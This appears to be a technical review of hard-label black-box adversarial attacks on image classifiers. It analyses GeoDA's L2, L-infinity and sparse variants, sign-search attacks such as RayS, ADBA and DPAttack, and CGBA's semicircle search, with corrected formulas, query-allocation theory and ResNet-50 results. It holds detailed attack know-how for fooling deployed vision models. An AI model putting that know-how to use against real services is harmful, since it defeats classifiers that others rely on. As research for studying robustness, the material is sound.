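The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any coordinate, so the best perturbation changes every coordinate by the same amount. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so the best perturbation changes only the coordinate that brings the image closest to the plane for the same size of change.

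### An error in the printed formula

Rahmati and colleagues give the general solution (their Equation 13) as sign(ŵ)/‖ŵ‖_q, which lacks the factor |ŵ_i|^(q−1). GeoDA finds the perturbation's length by searching until the label changes, so only the direction matters. The printed formula gives the direction sign(ŵ) for every p, which is correct for the L-infinity norm. For the L2 norm, it would give the direction (1, 1, 1) in the example, and the perturbation would be 8 percent longer than necessary. In 150,528 dimensions, it would be about 25 percent longer if the coordinates of ŵ follow a bell curve. For the L1 norm, the formula would change every coordinate instead of one.

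The preprint and the conference version contain the same incorrect formula, but it is probably a misprint. Shortly afterwards, the paper gives the L2 update as x + r̂ŵ, where r̂ is the distance the search finds, and this update follows from the correct formula but not from the printed one.

The pseudocode's second error is that it measures r̂ along v but then moves the image by r̂ along ŵ. The two directions are the same for the L2 norm but not for the L-infinity norm. There, an r̂ of 0.009 means changing every pixel value by 0.009, an L2 distance of about 3.5. Moving the image 0.009 along ŵ, which has length 1, would barely change it and would leave its label the same. The running text gives the correct rule, x + r̂v.

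### The L-infinity attack

For the L-infinity norm, GeoDA searches along sign(ŵ), which keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the estimated normal ŵ. If the boundary is flat and the coordinates of the true normal follow a bell curve, only about 52 percent of these signs are correct after 1,000 queries in the full input space, 55 percent after 5,000 and 59 percent after 20,000.

This small majority is enough to reach the boundary because the contributions of 150,528 coordinates add up. The errors also fall mostly on coordinates where w_i is small, which contribute least. Under the same assumptions, the search ends at 1/cos θ times the minimal L-infinity distance, where θ is the angle between ŵ and w. The L2 attack has the same ratio, so discarding the magnitudes makes the result no worse relative to the minimum.

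Rahmati and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-50 with 350 correctly classified ImageNet images. These are the median L-infinity distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJumpAttack | GeoDA, full space | GeoDA, subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| 5,000 | 0.185 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| 20,000 | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

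In full space, GeoDA's perturbations are 15 to 29 percent smaller than HopSkipJumpAttack's. GeoDA's shrink from about 14 brightness levels out of 255 at 1,000 queries to a little over two at 20,000. Using the low-frequency subspace makes a larger difference than the choice between these two attacks. GeoDA reaches a perturbation size of 0.022 with 1,000 queries in the subspace but needs 5,000 in full space. The Boundary Attack's figures are a weak benchmark because that attack reduces the L2 distance.

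The L2 results give a rough check on the L-infinity distances. On a flat boundary, a noisy estimate that gives an L2 distance D should give an L-infinity distance of about 1.25·D/√d. For GeoDA's median L2 distances in the subspace, this formula predicts 0.026, 0.008 and 0.003, very close to the measured values. In full space it predicts 0.038, 0.011 and 0.003, but the measured values are 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6 times as large. The paper does not discuss this gap. The boundary may bend differently along the fine-grained sign patterns that full-space noise produces, but the experiments do not test that.

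Rahmati and colleagues prove convergence, and derive how to divide queries among iterations, only for the L2 norm. The L-infinity version can fail to reach the smallest perturbation even if the attacker knows every normal exactly. Suppose the source image is at (0, 0) and the boundary is the curve x₁ = 1 + x₂²/20, with the adversarial side to its right. The smallest L-infinity perturbation is (1, 0). At any boundary point with positive x₂, the normal points right and slightly down, so its signs are (+1, −1) and the search ends at (1.056, −1.056). There the normal points right and slightly up, so the next search ends at (1.056, 1.056). The attack alternates between these two points however many iterations it runs, and its perturbation stays 5.6 percent larger than the smallest one.

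### Later attacks that search for signs

When the decision boundary is a plane whose normal has no zero coordinates, the best L-infinity perturbation changes every value by the same amount r, up or down, so it equals r·d, where every entry of d is +1 or −1. Several attacks search for these signs directly, without estimating a normal. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) states that earlier work proved the best perturbation always has this form, but the curve above is a counterexample, since its best perturbation is (1, 0). *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* says more cautiously that researchers have often observed this property.

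RayS, the first attack of this kind, starts with +1 for every pixel value. It flips the signs in one half of the list, then the other, keeping each flip that brings the boundary closer. It then repeats this with quarters, eighths and so on. With w = (3, −2, 1) and c = 6, the direction (1, 1, 1) reaches the plane at distance 6/2 = 3. Flipping the second sign shortens the distance to 6/6 = 1.

RayS measures each new distance by binary search. ADBA saves most of those queries by comparing two flips. It tries both at the current perturbation size. If only one fools the classifier, ADBA keeps that one, and if neither does, it keeps the old direction. If both do, it tries smaller sizes until only one does. Another version by Wang and colleagues chooses these sizes from the statistical distribution of boundary distances and needs four queries per pair on average. At that rate, about 1,000 queries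 are enough to test every block down to 1/256 of the image, or 588 values each.

Flipping a block of signs helps only if most of the block's influence is in the same direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, from January 2026, notes that equal blocks often cut across regions of the image where the signs agree, so gains and losses within a block cancel. Its attack, DPAttack, keeps the connected regions of its starting pattern of signs together as it searches. An attack of this kind does not need to get most signs right. The paper cites findings from SignHunter, a score-based attack, that correct signs for the 20 to 30 percent of values with the largest gradients are enough to fool classifiers more than 70 percent of the time.

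The paper calls ADBA the best previous non-targeted L-infinity attack and reports that DPAttack has higher success rates with fewer queries, especially when the query budget is low. Success for these attacks means a perturbation below a fixed limit, so their success rates are not comparable with GeoDA's median distances. But the advantage at low budgets is plausible, because after 100 full-space queries the flat-boundary formula puts GeoDA's search at 49 times the minimal distance, whereas a sign search may already have usefully flipped the signs of large blocks.

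### Sparse GeoDA

The L1 solution changes a single coordinate, by more than a real image allows. In Liu and colleagues' test, DeepFool's perturbations on ResNet-50 had an L2 norm of about 0.16. If the normal's coordinates follow a bell curve, reaching a plane at that distance by changing one pixel value would take a change of about 14, but pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

Rahmati and colleagues therefore add limits l and u on the pixel values:

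minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to w·(x + v − x_B) = 0 and l ≤ x + v ≤ u.

GeoDA's sparse attack first runs the L2 attack to get a boundary point and an estimate ŵ. It ranks the coordinates by |ŵ_i| and pushes the top k to their limits, upwards where ŵ_i is positive and downwards where it is negative. It chooses the smallest k for which the image reaches the estimated plane. Each additional coordinate moves the image towards that plane or leaves it where it was, so a binary search finds this k in at most 18 steps. These steps are arithmetic on ŵ and use no queries.

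Suppose each coordinate in the example can change by at most 1.5. Changing the first by 1.5 gives w·v = 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, which is less than the 6 needed to reach the plane. Changing the second by 1.5 as well gives 4.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 7.5, so k = 2 and the perturbation is (1.5, 1.5, 0), with an L1 norm of 3. The exact solution would change the second coordinate by only 0.75, just enough to reach the plane, for an L1 norm of 2.25. GeoDA's perturbation goes slightly past the plane, which makes it a little more likely to work on the real boundary.

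Rahmati and colleagues report the number of changed values, but the ranking is better suited to minimizing the L1 norm. A pixel value of 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, so raising it achieves little even if its ŵ_i is large. Suppose c is 3 and the first coordinate can change by only 0.2. GeoDA pushes it first, for a gain of 0.6, and then still has to push the second, which would have been enough alone with its gain of 3. Ranking the coordinates by |ŵ_i| times the available change would minimize the number of changed values.

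### Why the sparse perturbation can miss

The L2 and L-infinity attacks end with a search for the point where the label changes, but the sparse attack stops at an estimated plane, so the classifier may still label its image correctly.

An error in ŵ is one cause of failure. Suppose the boundary point is (1, 1, 1) and the true normal is (2, 1, 3), about 38 degrees from the estimate (3, 2, 1). Both planes pass through the boundary point. To reach either plane, a perturbation must have a dot product of at least 6 with that plane's normal. The perturbation (1.5, 1.5, 0) gives 7.5 with the estimated normal but only 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 4.5 with the true one, so the attack fails.

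Curvature is another cause, because the sparse image is far from the point where the attack estimated the normal. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, pushing 2.36 percent of them to their limits moves the image about 34 units in the L2 norm, compared with GeoDA's median L2 perturbation of 3.35 with 5,000 queries. With the radius of curvature of 780 estimated earlier for ResNet-50, the boundary is about 0.8 away from its tangent plane after a sideways move of 34, more than the estimated minimal distance of 0.6.

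Rahmati and colleagues compensate by moving the plane farther away. They replace x_B with x_B + ζ(x_B − x), where ζ ≥ 0, so the total the perturbation must reach rises from c to (1 + ζ)c. With ζ = 0.3, the target in the example is 7.8. Changing two coordinates is no longer enough, so the attack changes all three. On the true plane, (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) scores 9, well above 6, so the attack now succeeds. A larger ζ fools the classifier more often but makes the perturbation less sparse.

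Their results on ResNet-50, with the median share of changed values, were:

| Attack | Queries | Images fooled | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse GeoDA | 500 | 88.44% | 4.29% |
| Sparse GeoDA | 2,000 | 90.25% | 3.04% |
| Sparse GeoDA | 10,000 | 91.17% | 2.36% |
| SparseFool (white-box) | | 100% | 0.23% |

Using 20 times as many queries reduces the number of changed values by 45 percent, from about 6,460 to 3,550, and raises the success rate by less than three percentage points. The success rates depend on ζ, so a different choice could improve either the success rate or the number of changed values at the expense of the other. None of the three rates corresponds to a whole number of images out of 350, so the sparse test may have used a different set. Each pixel has three colour values, so changing 2.36 percent of the values can affect up to about 7 percent of the pixels. The changes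 are also easy to see. In their supplement, Rahmati and colleagues magnify the L2 and L-infinity perturbations to make them visible but leave the sparse ones as they are.

SparseFool changes only about 350 values, a tenth as many. It also linearizes the boundary, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) notes, but it has access to the network's true gradients. It is no longer the standard for white-box attacks. The same paper calls Sparse-PGD the strongest white-box attack for a fixed number of pixels, and compares attacks on ImageNet with limits as low as 50 pixels, about 0.1 percent of a 224 by 224 image.

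### Sparse attacks that undo changes

Other hard-label sparse attacks start with an image that already fools the classifier, then restore values to the original without using a plane. They query the classifier to check that the label stays wrong. *SegPAR* (2026), which adapts hard-label sparse attacks to models that label every pixel, names Pointwise and SparseEvo as the representative methods. Pointwise restores pixels greedily. SparseEvo keeps a population of binary masks that record which values stay changed, and improves them by evolutionary search.

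Restoring values one at a time would take 150,528 queries for a single pass over an ImageNet image, but restoring large groups fails once few unnecessary changes remain. In *RLGPA*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) train a small network during the attack to choose the group size and the order of tests. The standard group contains 0.2 percent of the values that are still changed, so groups shrink from about 300 values to one as the perturbation becomes sparser. The attack keeps a restoration only if the image still fools the classifier, so unlike Sparse GeoDA it can't end with the correct label.

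When at most 0.5 percent of the values could be changed, Zhou and colleagues report success rates of 75.5 percent on ResNet-50 and 73.0 percent on a vision transformer, compared with 29.0 and 15.5 percent for SparseEvo. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 1 percent, their attack succeeded 61 percent of the time, SparseEvo 25 percent and Pointwise never. The tests differ from GeoDA's, but on most images Zhou and colleagues' attack changed less than a quarter of GeoDA's median share of values at 10,000 queries. GeoDA's sparse attack succeeded 88 percent of the time with only 500 queries, so it may still be useful to an attacker who can accept several thousand visible changes.

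## How GeoDA divides its queries among iterations

GeoDA's L2 attack runs the same loop as non-targeted qFool, but it calculates each iteration's number of queries in advance instead of deciding during the attack. To derive this allocation, Rahmati and colleagues first assume exact normals on a curved boundary, then add the error from noisy normals, and finally minimize that error for a fixed query budget.

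### Why one iteration is not enough

On a curved boundary, the normal at the first boundary point differs from the normal at the boundary point nearest to the original image. A search along the first normal therefore misses the nearest point, no matter how many queries the attacker uses to estimate that normal.

A sphere shows how quickly repetition corrects this. Suppose the boundary is a sphere of radius R with the source image inside it, at a minimal distance r from the surface. The source is then R − r from the centre. Let r_t be the distance from the source to the current boundary point, and θ_t the angle between the direction to that point and the direction to the nearest one. Elementary geometry gives

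r_t = −(R − r)·cos θ_t + √(R² − (R − r)²·sin² θ_t).

The exact normal at the current boundary point lies along the line from the centre through that point. The next search starts at the source and runs parallel to this line, so its angle θ_(t+1) equals the angle at the centre in the triangle formed by the centre, the source and the boundary point. The side opposite that angle has length r_t. The side of length R is opposite the angle at the source, which is 180° − θ_t and has the same sine as θ_t. The law of sines then gives

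sin θ_(t+1) = (r_t/R)·sin θ_t.

The angle shrinks as long as r_t is smaller than R. The same rule holds when the source is outside the sphere and the boundary bends away from it, provided the search meets the sphere at all. The only difference is that the search direction then switches from one side of the nearest point to the other at each iteration. With R = 10, r = 1 and a first boundary point 30° off, the two cases develop as follows:

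| Iteration | Angle, source inside | Distance, source inside | Angle, source outside | Distance, source outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30° | 1.136 | 30° | 1.175 |
| 1 | 3.3° | 1.0015 | 3.4° | 1.0019 |
| 2 | 0.33° | 1.000015 | 0.34° | 1.000019 |

One iteration removes about 99 percent of the excess distance. A worse start makes little difference here. If the first boundary point is 85° off and the source is inside the sphere, the distance falls from 3.64 to 1.07 and then to 1.0007.

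### Theorem 1 and its convergence rate

Theorem 1 in the GeoDA paper states that if the boundary's curvature κ satisfies κr < 1, the distances converge linearly to the minimal distance r. Linear convergence means that the excess distance r_t − r is eventually multiplied by the same factor λ < 1 in every iteration. The theorem assumes unlimited queries, so that every normal is exact.

The spherical model gives the value of λ. For small angles, the formula for r_t simplifies to

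r_t − r ≈ r(R − r)/(2R) · θ_t².

Near the minimum, r_t is close to r, so each iteration multiplies the angle by r/R and the excess by (r/R)². In the example, (r/R)² is 0.01, which matches the table. If the source is outside the sphere, R + r replaces R − r in the formula, but the rate is the same.

Rahmati and colleagues print a different rate, λ = r²(R − r)/(R²(R + r)), which would be 0.0082 in the example. The difference apparently comes from a mistake in applying the law of cosines. Their proof puts the source inside the sphere, and their formula for r_t correctly uses R − r as the source's distance from the centre, but they use R + r when they relate r_t to the next angle. Repeating their calculation with R − r gives (r/R)².

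The paper makes another slip in treating a source outside the sphere. It states that r_t decreases as the angle grows and concludes that r_t < r_(t+1), which would mean that the perturbation gets longer. In fact r_t increases with the angle, so the perturbation gets shorter and the attack converges.

More seriously, the proof covers only spheres, while the theorem is about any boundary of bounded curvature. Suppose the source lies between two parallel planes, at a distance of 1 from one and 1.5 from the other. The largest ball that fits between them has a radius of 1.25, so even under the 2016 study's strict definition of curvature, κ and κr are both 0.8, which satisfies the condition. If the first boundary point lies on the farther plane, the exact normal leads to a distance of 1.5, and every later iteration returns to the same point. Theorem 1 therefore concerns convergence to a nearby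 minimum, which need not be the smallest perturbation. This case is realistic for a non-targeted attack because different wrong classes may surround the source image.

### Adding the error from noisy normals

With a limited budget, the attacker has N queries to spread over T iterations, and iteration i gets N_i of them. Theorem 2 bounds the final distance r̂_T by

λ^T·(r₀ − r) − e(N) ≤ r̂_T − r ≤ λ^T·(r₀ − r) + e(N),

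where r₀ is the distance to the first boundary point and

e(N) = γ · Σ λ^(T−i) · r_i/√N_i.

The first term comes from curvature and vanishes as the number of iterations grows. The second term comes from noise. The constant γ is the numerator of the error bound in Lemma 2 and is about 390 for an image with 150,528 values. Iteration i adds an error of up to γ·r_i/√N_i, and each of the T − i iterations after it multiplies that error by λ. The upper bound describes the worst case, where every error lengthens the perturbation, and the lower bound describes the best case, where every error shortens it.

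An early error therefore matters less than a late one. If λ is 0.6, an error in the first of ten iterations shrinks to 1 percent of its size by the end. Rahmati and colleagues similarly explain that noise is small relative to the possible improvement at the start, so the attacker can save queries there.

The same reasoning applies to optimization in general. Friedlander and Schmidt (2011), in *Hybrid Deterministic-Stochastic Methods for Data Fitting*, analysed gradient descent with gradients estimated from a sample of the data. Each step multiplies the remaining error by a factor below 1 and adds a term for the noise in the gradient. They proved that the method still converges linearly if the noise term shrinks geometrically, and that a growing sample achieves this while early steps need little computation. Practitioners had long enlarged their samples this way without a theory.

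### The optimal allocation

To find the best division of N queries, GeoDA minimizes e(N) while keeping the total fixed. The factor γλ^T is the same for every division, so the problem is to

minimize Σ λ^(−i)·r_i/√N_i subject to Σ N_i = N.

A Lagrange multiplier α turns the constraint into a price per query. At the optimum, one more query must bring the same benefit in every iteration:

½ · λ^(−i) · r_i · N_i^(−3/2) = α.

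Solving for N_i gives

N_i = (λ^(−i)·r_i/(2α))^(2/3).

If the distances r_i are already close to r, they are nearly equal and the ratio of successive allocations is

N_(i+1)/N_i ≈ λ^(−2/3).

This result is Theorem 3. The power 2/3 arises because the error falls only as the inverse square root of the number of queries, so putting them all in the last iteration would be wasteful.

GeoDA uses λ = 0.6, so the factor is 1.41. Rahmati and colleagues also set the first iteration at 70 queries, because a schedule with many iterations could otherwise leave it with too few. The number of iterations then follows from the budget. Ten iterations use 5,026 queries in total, and the table shows how far a search along the estimated normal would go on a flat boundary in full space, first using only the current iteration's queries and then pooling all queries so far:

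| Iteration | Queries | Total so far | Distance ÷ minimum, current queries only | Distance ÷ minimum, all queries pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 58 | 58 |
| 2 | 98 | 168 | 49 | 37 |
| 3 | 138 | 307 | 41 | 28 |
| 4 | 194 | 501 | 35 | 22 |
| 5 | 273 | 774 | 29 | 18 |
| 6 | 384 | 1,159 | 25 | 14 |
| 7 | 540 | 1,699 | 21 | 12 |
| 8 | 759 | 2,458 | 18 | 9.9 |
| 9 | 1,067 | 3,525 | 15 | 8.3 |
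| 10 | 1,500 | 5,026 | 13 | 6.9 |

Solving the schedule for the number of iterations gives 5.6 for a budget of 1,000 queries, 10.0 for 5,000 and 14.0 for 20,000, which round to the 6, 10 and 14 that Rahmati and colleagues report. The calculation counts only the noisy queries used to estimate normals. Each iteration also needs a search for the boundary, which takes perhaps 10 to 26 queries. This adds noticeably to the early iterations but not to the late ones.

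The last column matters because Rahmati and colleagues mention that GeoDA can keep the estimates from earlier iterations. Pooling nearly halves the final distance in this example. The older queries estimate normals at other boundary points, but those normals differ little compared with the noise. On a sphere of radius 100, the normal at a point 20 units to the side of the nearest point is 11.5° off, so a noise vector there still contributes 98 percent of its signal. Theorems 2 and 3 assume that each iteration uses only its own queries.

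### Does the argument hold?

The proof of Theorem 2 has a gap. It sets the noisy distance r̂_t equal to r_t·‖ŵ‖, then uses the error in ŵ to bound how far ‖ŵ‖ can be from 1. But GeoDA scales ŵ to length 1, so r̂_t would equal r_t no matter how poor the estimate was. Noise lengthens the search by turning ŵ away from the normal, and the proof doesn't account for this change in angle.

The missing step follows from the angle formula for a flat boundary, which gives a search distance of r·√(1 + πd/(2N_i)). When N_i is far below d, this is approximately r·√(πd/(2N_i)), which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, as the theorem assumes. For 150,528 dimensions the constant is 486 instead of 390, but this does not affect the allocation. The factor λ^(−2/3) therefore still holds in the range where GeoDA usually operates, even though the proof is faulty.

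With many more queries than dimensions, the excess distance is about r·πd/(4N_i), which is proportional to 1/N_i. Minimizing Σ λ^(−i)/N_i for a fixed total number of queries makes N_i grow by a factor of λ^(−1/2) per iteration, or 1.29 when λ is 0.6. The gradient method of Friedlander and Schmidt has the same form, because its noise term is the squared gradient error.

GeoDA can fall outside the first range when it samples from a subspace. *CGBA* describes GeoDA's default subspace as having about 5,600 dimensions. With a budget of 20,000 queries, the last iteration gets about 5,900, so πm/(2N_i) is about 1.5. Neither approximation is accurate at that value, and the best factor is between 1.29 and 1.41.

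The assumption that all the distances r_i are nearly equal is more doubtful. Without it, the growth factor is (r_(i+1)/(λ·r_i))^(2/3). Early in an attack, r_i is much larger than r, so an iteration that multiplies the excess by λ also multiplies the whole distance by about λ. The fraction is then close to 1, and the optimal number of queries hardly grows from one iteration to the next.

Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance r, the first one found is at 60r, and λ is 0.6. The distance is 36r after one iteration and 1.36r after ten. The exact formula gives the tenth iteration 2.4 times as many queries as the first, while GeoDA's schedule gives it 21 times as many. By the theorem's measure, e(N), an even split of the 5,026 queries would be 13 percent better than GeoDA's schedule in this example, and the optimal split would be 4 percent better than the even one. Rahmati and colleagues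 acknowledge that they analyse only the limit of many iterations, but write that their simulations support the result for a limited number too.

The bound is also too loose to predict the result of an attack. Even if every r_i equaled its smallest possible value, r, the error term for the ten-iteration schedule would be 34r. The lower bound on the final distance would then be negative, and the upper bound would be nearly three times the 13r that the flat-boundary formula gives without pooling.

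### Where λ = 0.6 comes from

According to Theorem 1, λ should follow from the curvature, but the printed formula cannot give 0.6 for any curvature. Its maximum is about 0.09, when the minimal distance r is 0.62 times the radius of curvature R. The corrected rate, (r/R)², reaches 0.6 only when R is 1.3 times r. The random-subspace experiment of 2016 suggested that R is typically about 1,300 times r, which corresponds to a λ of less than one in a million.

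Sun's slices were much more curved, but they don't give 0.6 either. For non-targeted attacks at distances below 10, the radius was about twice the distance to the current boundary point. At a distance of 5, the radius is therefore about 10, and if the minimal distance is 0.6, (r/R)² is about 0.004.

Rahmati and colleagues tuned λ, which sets how fast the allocation grows, by running the attack on ten images outside their test set. They tried values from 0 to 1 with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries, and chose 0.6 because performance was worst near both ends of the range. The plotted L2 distances lie roughly between 12 and 28, so λ changed the distance by a factor of about two at most. They then used 0.6 for budgets of up to 20,000 queries. Because they chose 0.6 for the attack's performance, it does not measure the boundary's curvature.

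A λ taken from the spherical model would give a very different schedule. With R = 10r, λ is 0.01 and each iteration gets 21.5 times as many queries as the one before. Starting from 70, the second iteration would use about 1,500 queries and the third 32,000. An attack with a budget of a few thousand queries would use a small batch to find a better boundary point and almost all the rest at that point, much as qFool did on the images that needed only two iterations.

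### How the schedule performed

Rahmati and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the same query budget: all queries in a single iteration (λ near 0), an equal number in every iteration (λ = 1), and a number that grows with each iteration (λ = 0.6). The growing schedule produced the smallest perturbations, and the single iteration produced the largest. They plot the results but do not state how many iterations the equal split used or whether every version pooled its estimates.

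The GeoDA paper attributes the poor result of the single iteration to curvature, because under Theorem 2 an excess of λ·(r₀ − r) remains after one iteration even with unlimited queries. With λ = 0.6 and a first boundary point at 60r, the excess would be about 35r. But a spherical boundary with a radius of 1,300r would leave almost no excess, because the normal at a point 60r to the side is 2.6° off, and a search along that exact normal would end within about 0.1 percent of the minimum.

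The typical curvature therefore can't explain why a single iteration does so badly. The first boundary point usually comes from a very noisy image. The boundary there may curve more sharply, or it may be the boundary with a wrong class that isn't found near the source image. The noise scale may also suit some boundary points better than others. If GeoDA pools its estimates, moving to a new point takes only a short search, so even a small improvement would justify it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it supports using several iterations and giving the later ones more queries.

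### Schedules that grow more slowly

HopSkipJumpAttack uses a simpler rule, in which Chen and colleagues give iteration t a batch of 100·√t queries so that the variance of the estimate falls as the attack proceeds. By this rule alone, budgets of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries allow about 6, 17 and 44 iterations, close to the 6, 17 and 42 that Rahmati and colleagues report for the attack. *CGBA* describes GeoDA's division of queries as optimal, but its own attack uses the square-root rule with a first batch of 30. A budget of 5,000 queries then allows about 39 iterations, the last with 187 queries, compared with 1,500 in GeoDA's last iteration.

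In GeoDA's model, the square-root rule would be a poor choice for large budgets. *On Sampling Rates in Simulation-Based Recursions* (Pasupathy, Glynn and colleagues, 2018) proves that when each step of a linearly converging method relies on a noisy estimate, the method achieves the best possible rate only if its sample sizes grow geometrically, by a factor within a limited band. For an estimate whose error falls as 1/√N, that band runs from 1 to 1/λ², which is 2.8 when λ = 0.6. GeoDA's factor of 1.41 is well inside it.

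If the factor is too large, the method runs out of iterations before it has corrected the effect of curvature. If the sample grows too slowly, noise in the latest estimate limits the accuracy of the result. With the square-root rule, the noise after t iterations is proportional to t^(−1/4), while the total number of queries grows as t^(3/2). Halving the error would take 64 times as many queries, compared with four times as many under a suitable geometric schedule.

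That calculation applies to attacks that restart from the source image and rely entirely on the latest estimate. HopSkipJumpAttack and CGBA use both the current boundary point and the estimated normal to find the next boundary point, so they keep progress from earlier iterations even if the latest batch is small. Frequent small corrections therefore suit them better than they would suit GeoDA without pooling. GeoDA's allocation would not necessarily improve an attack that uses its estimates differently.

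Large late batches also have a practical disadvantage. *SurFree* (2021), which presents an attack that doesn't estimate normals, plots the perturbation of one lizard image against the number of queries. It criticizes GeoDA and two similar attacks for long plateaus, during which they use queries on an estimate and the image does not improve. Under GeoDA's schedule, each plateau is 41 percent longer than the one before. An attacker who had not adjusted the schedule to the service's limit and was blocked after 5,000 queries would be left with the image from the ninth iteration, found about 1,500 queries earlier, because finishing the tenth takes 5,026 queries in total. Rahmati and colleagues avoid this in their tests by fixing the number of queries first and fitting the schedule to it, but a real attacker may not know when the service will stop answering.

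## Where curvature defeats the search along the normal

Non-targeted qFool and GeoDA search in a straight line from the source image along the estimated normal. This line reaches a flat boundary whenever the estimated normal is less than 90° from the true normal, but it may miss the adversarial region if the boundary curves.

### When the line misses

Suppose the adversarial region is a ball of radius R, and the source image lies outside it at a distance r from the surface. The centre of the ball is R + r away. A line that leaves the source at angle θ to the direction of the centre passes the centre at a distance of (R + r)·sin θ, so it hits the ball only if

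sin θ ≤ R/(R + r).

The angle can be at most 30° for R = r and 82° for R = 100r. But an estimate from 1,000 full-space queries is 86° from the normal, so the line hits the ball only if R is at least 473r. At exactly that radius, it grazes the ball after travelling 31r, twice as far as it would travel to a flat boundary.

The boundary can also bend the other way and wrap around the source image, which then lies inside a ball. Every line then reaches the boundary, and sooner than if the boundary were flat, but usually still far from the nearest point. Paiton and colleagues note that the nearest boundary point can have this kind of curvature only if R is larger than r. With a tighter bend, neighbouring boundary points would be closer to the source than that point.

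The table gives the length of the search in multiples of r for an image with 150,528 values:

| Queries | Angle θ | Smallest R the line can hit | Bends away, R = 100r | Flat | Wraps around, R = 100r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86° | 473r | misses | 15.4 | 9.1 |
| 5,000 | 82° | 95r | 11.3 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 20,000 | 74° | 24r | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

Researchers have found that the decision boundary near natural images mostly has negative curvature. This means it bends away from the source image, so a search along the normal could realistically miss it.

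The effect of missing the nearby adversarial region depends on whether the attack is targeted. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, point out that an image moved far enough in any direction will eventually lose its correct label. A non-targeted search that misses the nearby region therefore still finds a misclassified image, but with a large perturbation. A targeted search may never reach the target class.

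### Why the sharpest bends matter little

If R is the radius of the boundary's sharpest bend, the ball is a worst case, because a ball bends that sharply in every direction. The error in an estimated normal is spread randomly over about 150,000 directions along the boundary, and the boundary may be much flatter in most of them.

To see the effect, write the estimate as ŵ = cos θ·w + sin θ·e, where e is a unit vector along the boundary. After a distance t, the line has moved t·sin θ sideways, and the boundary has receded from its tangent plane by about t²·sin²θ/(2R), where R is now the radius of curvature in direction e. The line reaches the boundary if

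t·cos θ = r + t²·sin²θ/(2R)

has a solution, which requires tan²θ ≤ R/(2r). Because e is random, the curvature in its direction is close to the mean curvature. The angle formula gives tan²θ = πd/(2N), so the condition becomes

R ≥ πd·r/N,

where R is the radius that corresponds to the mean curvature. For N = 1,000 this is again 473r.

Suppose the boundary bends away from the source with radius r in 100 directions and is flat in all the others. An error of more than 30° entirely within those 100 directions would make the search miss the boundary. But an 86° error spread over all directions has only a small component in those 100, so the search still reaches the boundary after about 17r, compared with 15.4r if the boundary were flat.

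The condition also gives a minimum number of queries. If R is about 1,300r, as the random-subspace experiment of 2016 suggested, the attacker needs about 360 full-space queries for the line to hit the boundary. GeoDA's first five iterations use between 70 and 273 queries each, so all five would miss unless their estimates were pooled. The figure of 360 is rough because it extends a local description of the boundary over a distance of more than 50r.

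When an attack samples from a low-frequency subspace, the random errors in its estimate of the normal lie within that subspace, so the relevant average is the boundary's mean curvature there. This could be higher than the overall mean, since adversarial perturbations tend to lie at low frequencies and the boundary bends more in their directions. However, the smaller subspace also reduces the angle between the estimated and true normals, which helps the attacker.

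### Searching along a semicircle

The attack in *CGBA* estimates the normal in the same way as GeoDA but searches for a label change along a semicircle instead of along the normal. The semicircle runs from the source image to the current boundary point. It lies in the plane that contains these two points and the estimated normal direction, on the side towards which the estimated normal points.

If the current perturbation has length D, the point on the arc at angle ψ from the current direction lies D·cos ψ from the source, so no point on the arc is farther from the source than the current boundary point. If the estimate points the wrong way within the plane, the arc leaves the adversarial region immediately and the search returns the old point, which wastes the queries but leaves the perturbation no larger.

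The arc also works well when the boundary is flat. Any angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle, so the arc crosses a straight boundary where a line from the source meets it at 90°. This is the boundary point closest to the source in the plane of the arc.

In the two-dimensional example with the noisy normal (0.18, 0.98), CGBA starts from the boundary point (5, 0) and first tries ψ = 45°, where the image is adversarial at a distance of 3.54. At 67.5° the image is clean, at a distance of 1.91. Repeatedly halving the interval between these angles leads to 53.1°, where the distance is 3, the true minimum. The search along the same estimated normal ended at a distance of 3.35.

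With only two dimensions, the plane always contains the true normal, so the error in the estimate does no harm. In 150,528 dimensions the plane contains only a small part of the normal, and the gain is more modest. The current direction and the new estimate are nearly perpendicular there. Let D₀ be the current distance and D₁ the distance at which a search along the estimate would end. On a flat boundary, the nearest point in the plane is then at a distance D given by

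1/D² ≈ 1/D₀² + 1/D₁².

This is the formula for the height of a right-angled triangle with legs D₀ and D₁.

Starting from 60r, a search along the normal estimated from 1,000 queries ends at D₁ = 15.4r, and the semicircle search ends at 14.9r. A second estimate brings the semicircle search to 10.7r, and the tenth brings it to 4.9r, close to the 5.0r that a single estimate from all 10,000 queries would have given. The semicircle search therefore keeps the benefit of earlier queries without pooling the estimates. A search along each new normal would end at 15.4r every time unless the attacker pooled them.

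### How much curvature an exact normal tolerates

An appendix to *CGBA* compares the two searches on a parabola, assuming that the attacker knows the normal exactly. The source is at the origin of the search plane and the boundary is

y = x²/(4p) + h,

with the adversarial region above it. The minimal distance in this plane is h. The parameter p sets how wide the parabola opens, and the radius of curvature at its lowest point is 2p. Let a be the horizontal position of the current boundary point.

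The tangent there has slope a/(2p), so the search along the normal follows the line y = −(2p/a)·x. Setting the two expressions for y equal gives

x²/(4p) + (2p/a)·x + h = 0,

which has a real solution only if

a²h ≤ 4p³.

For example, when h = 1 and p = 0.5, the search works only from boundary points where a ≤ 0.71, even though the normal is exact.

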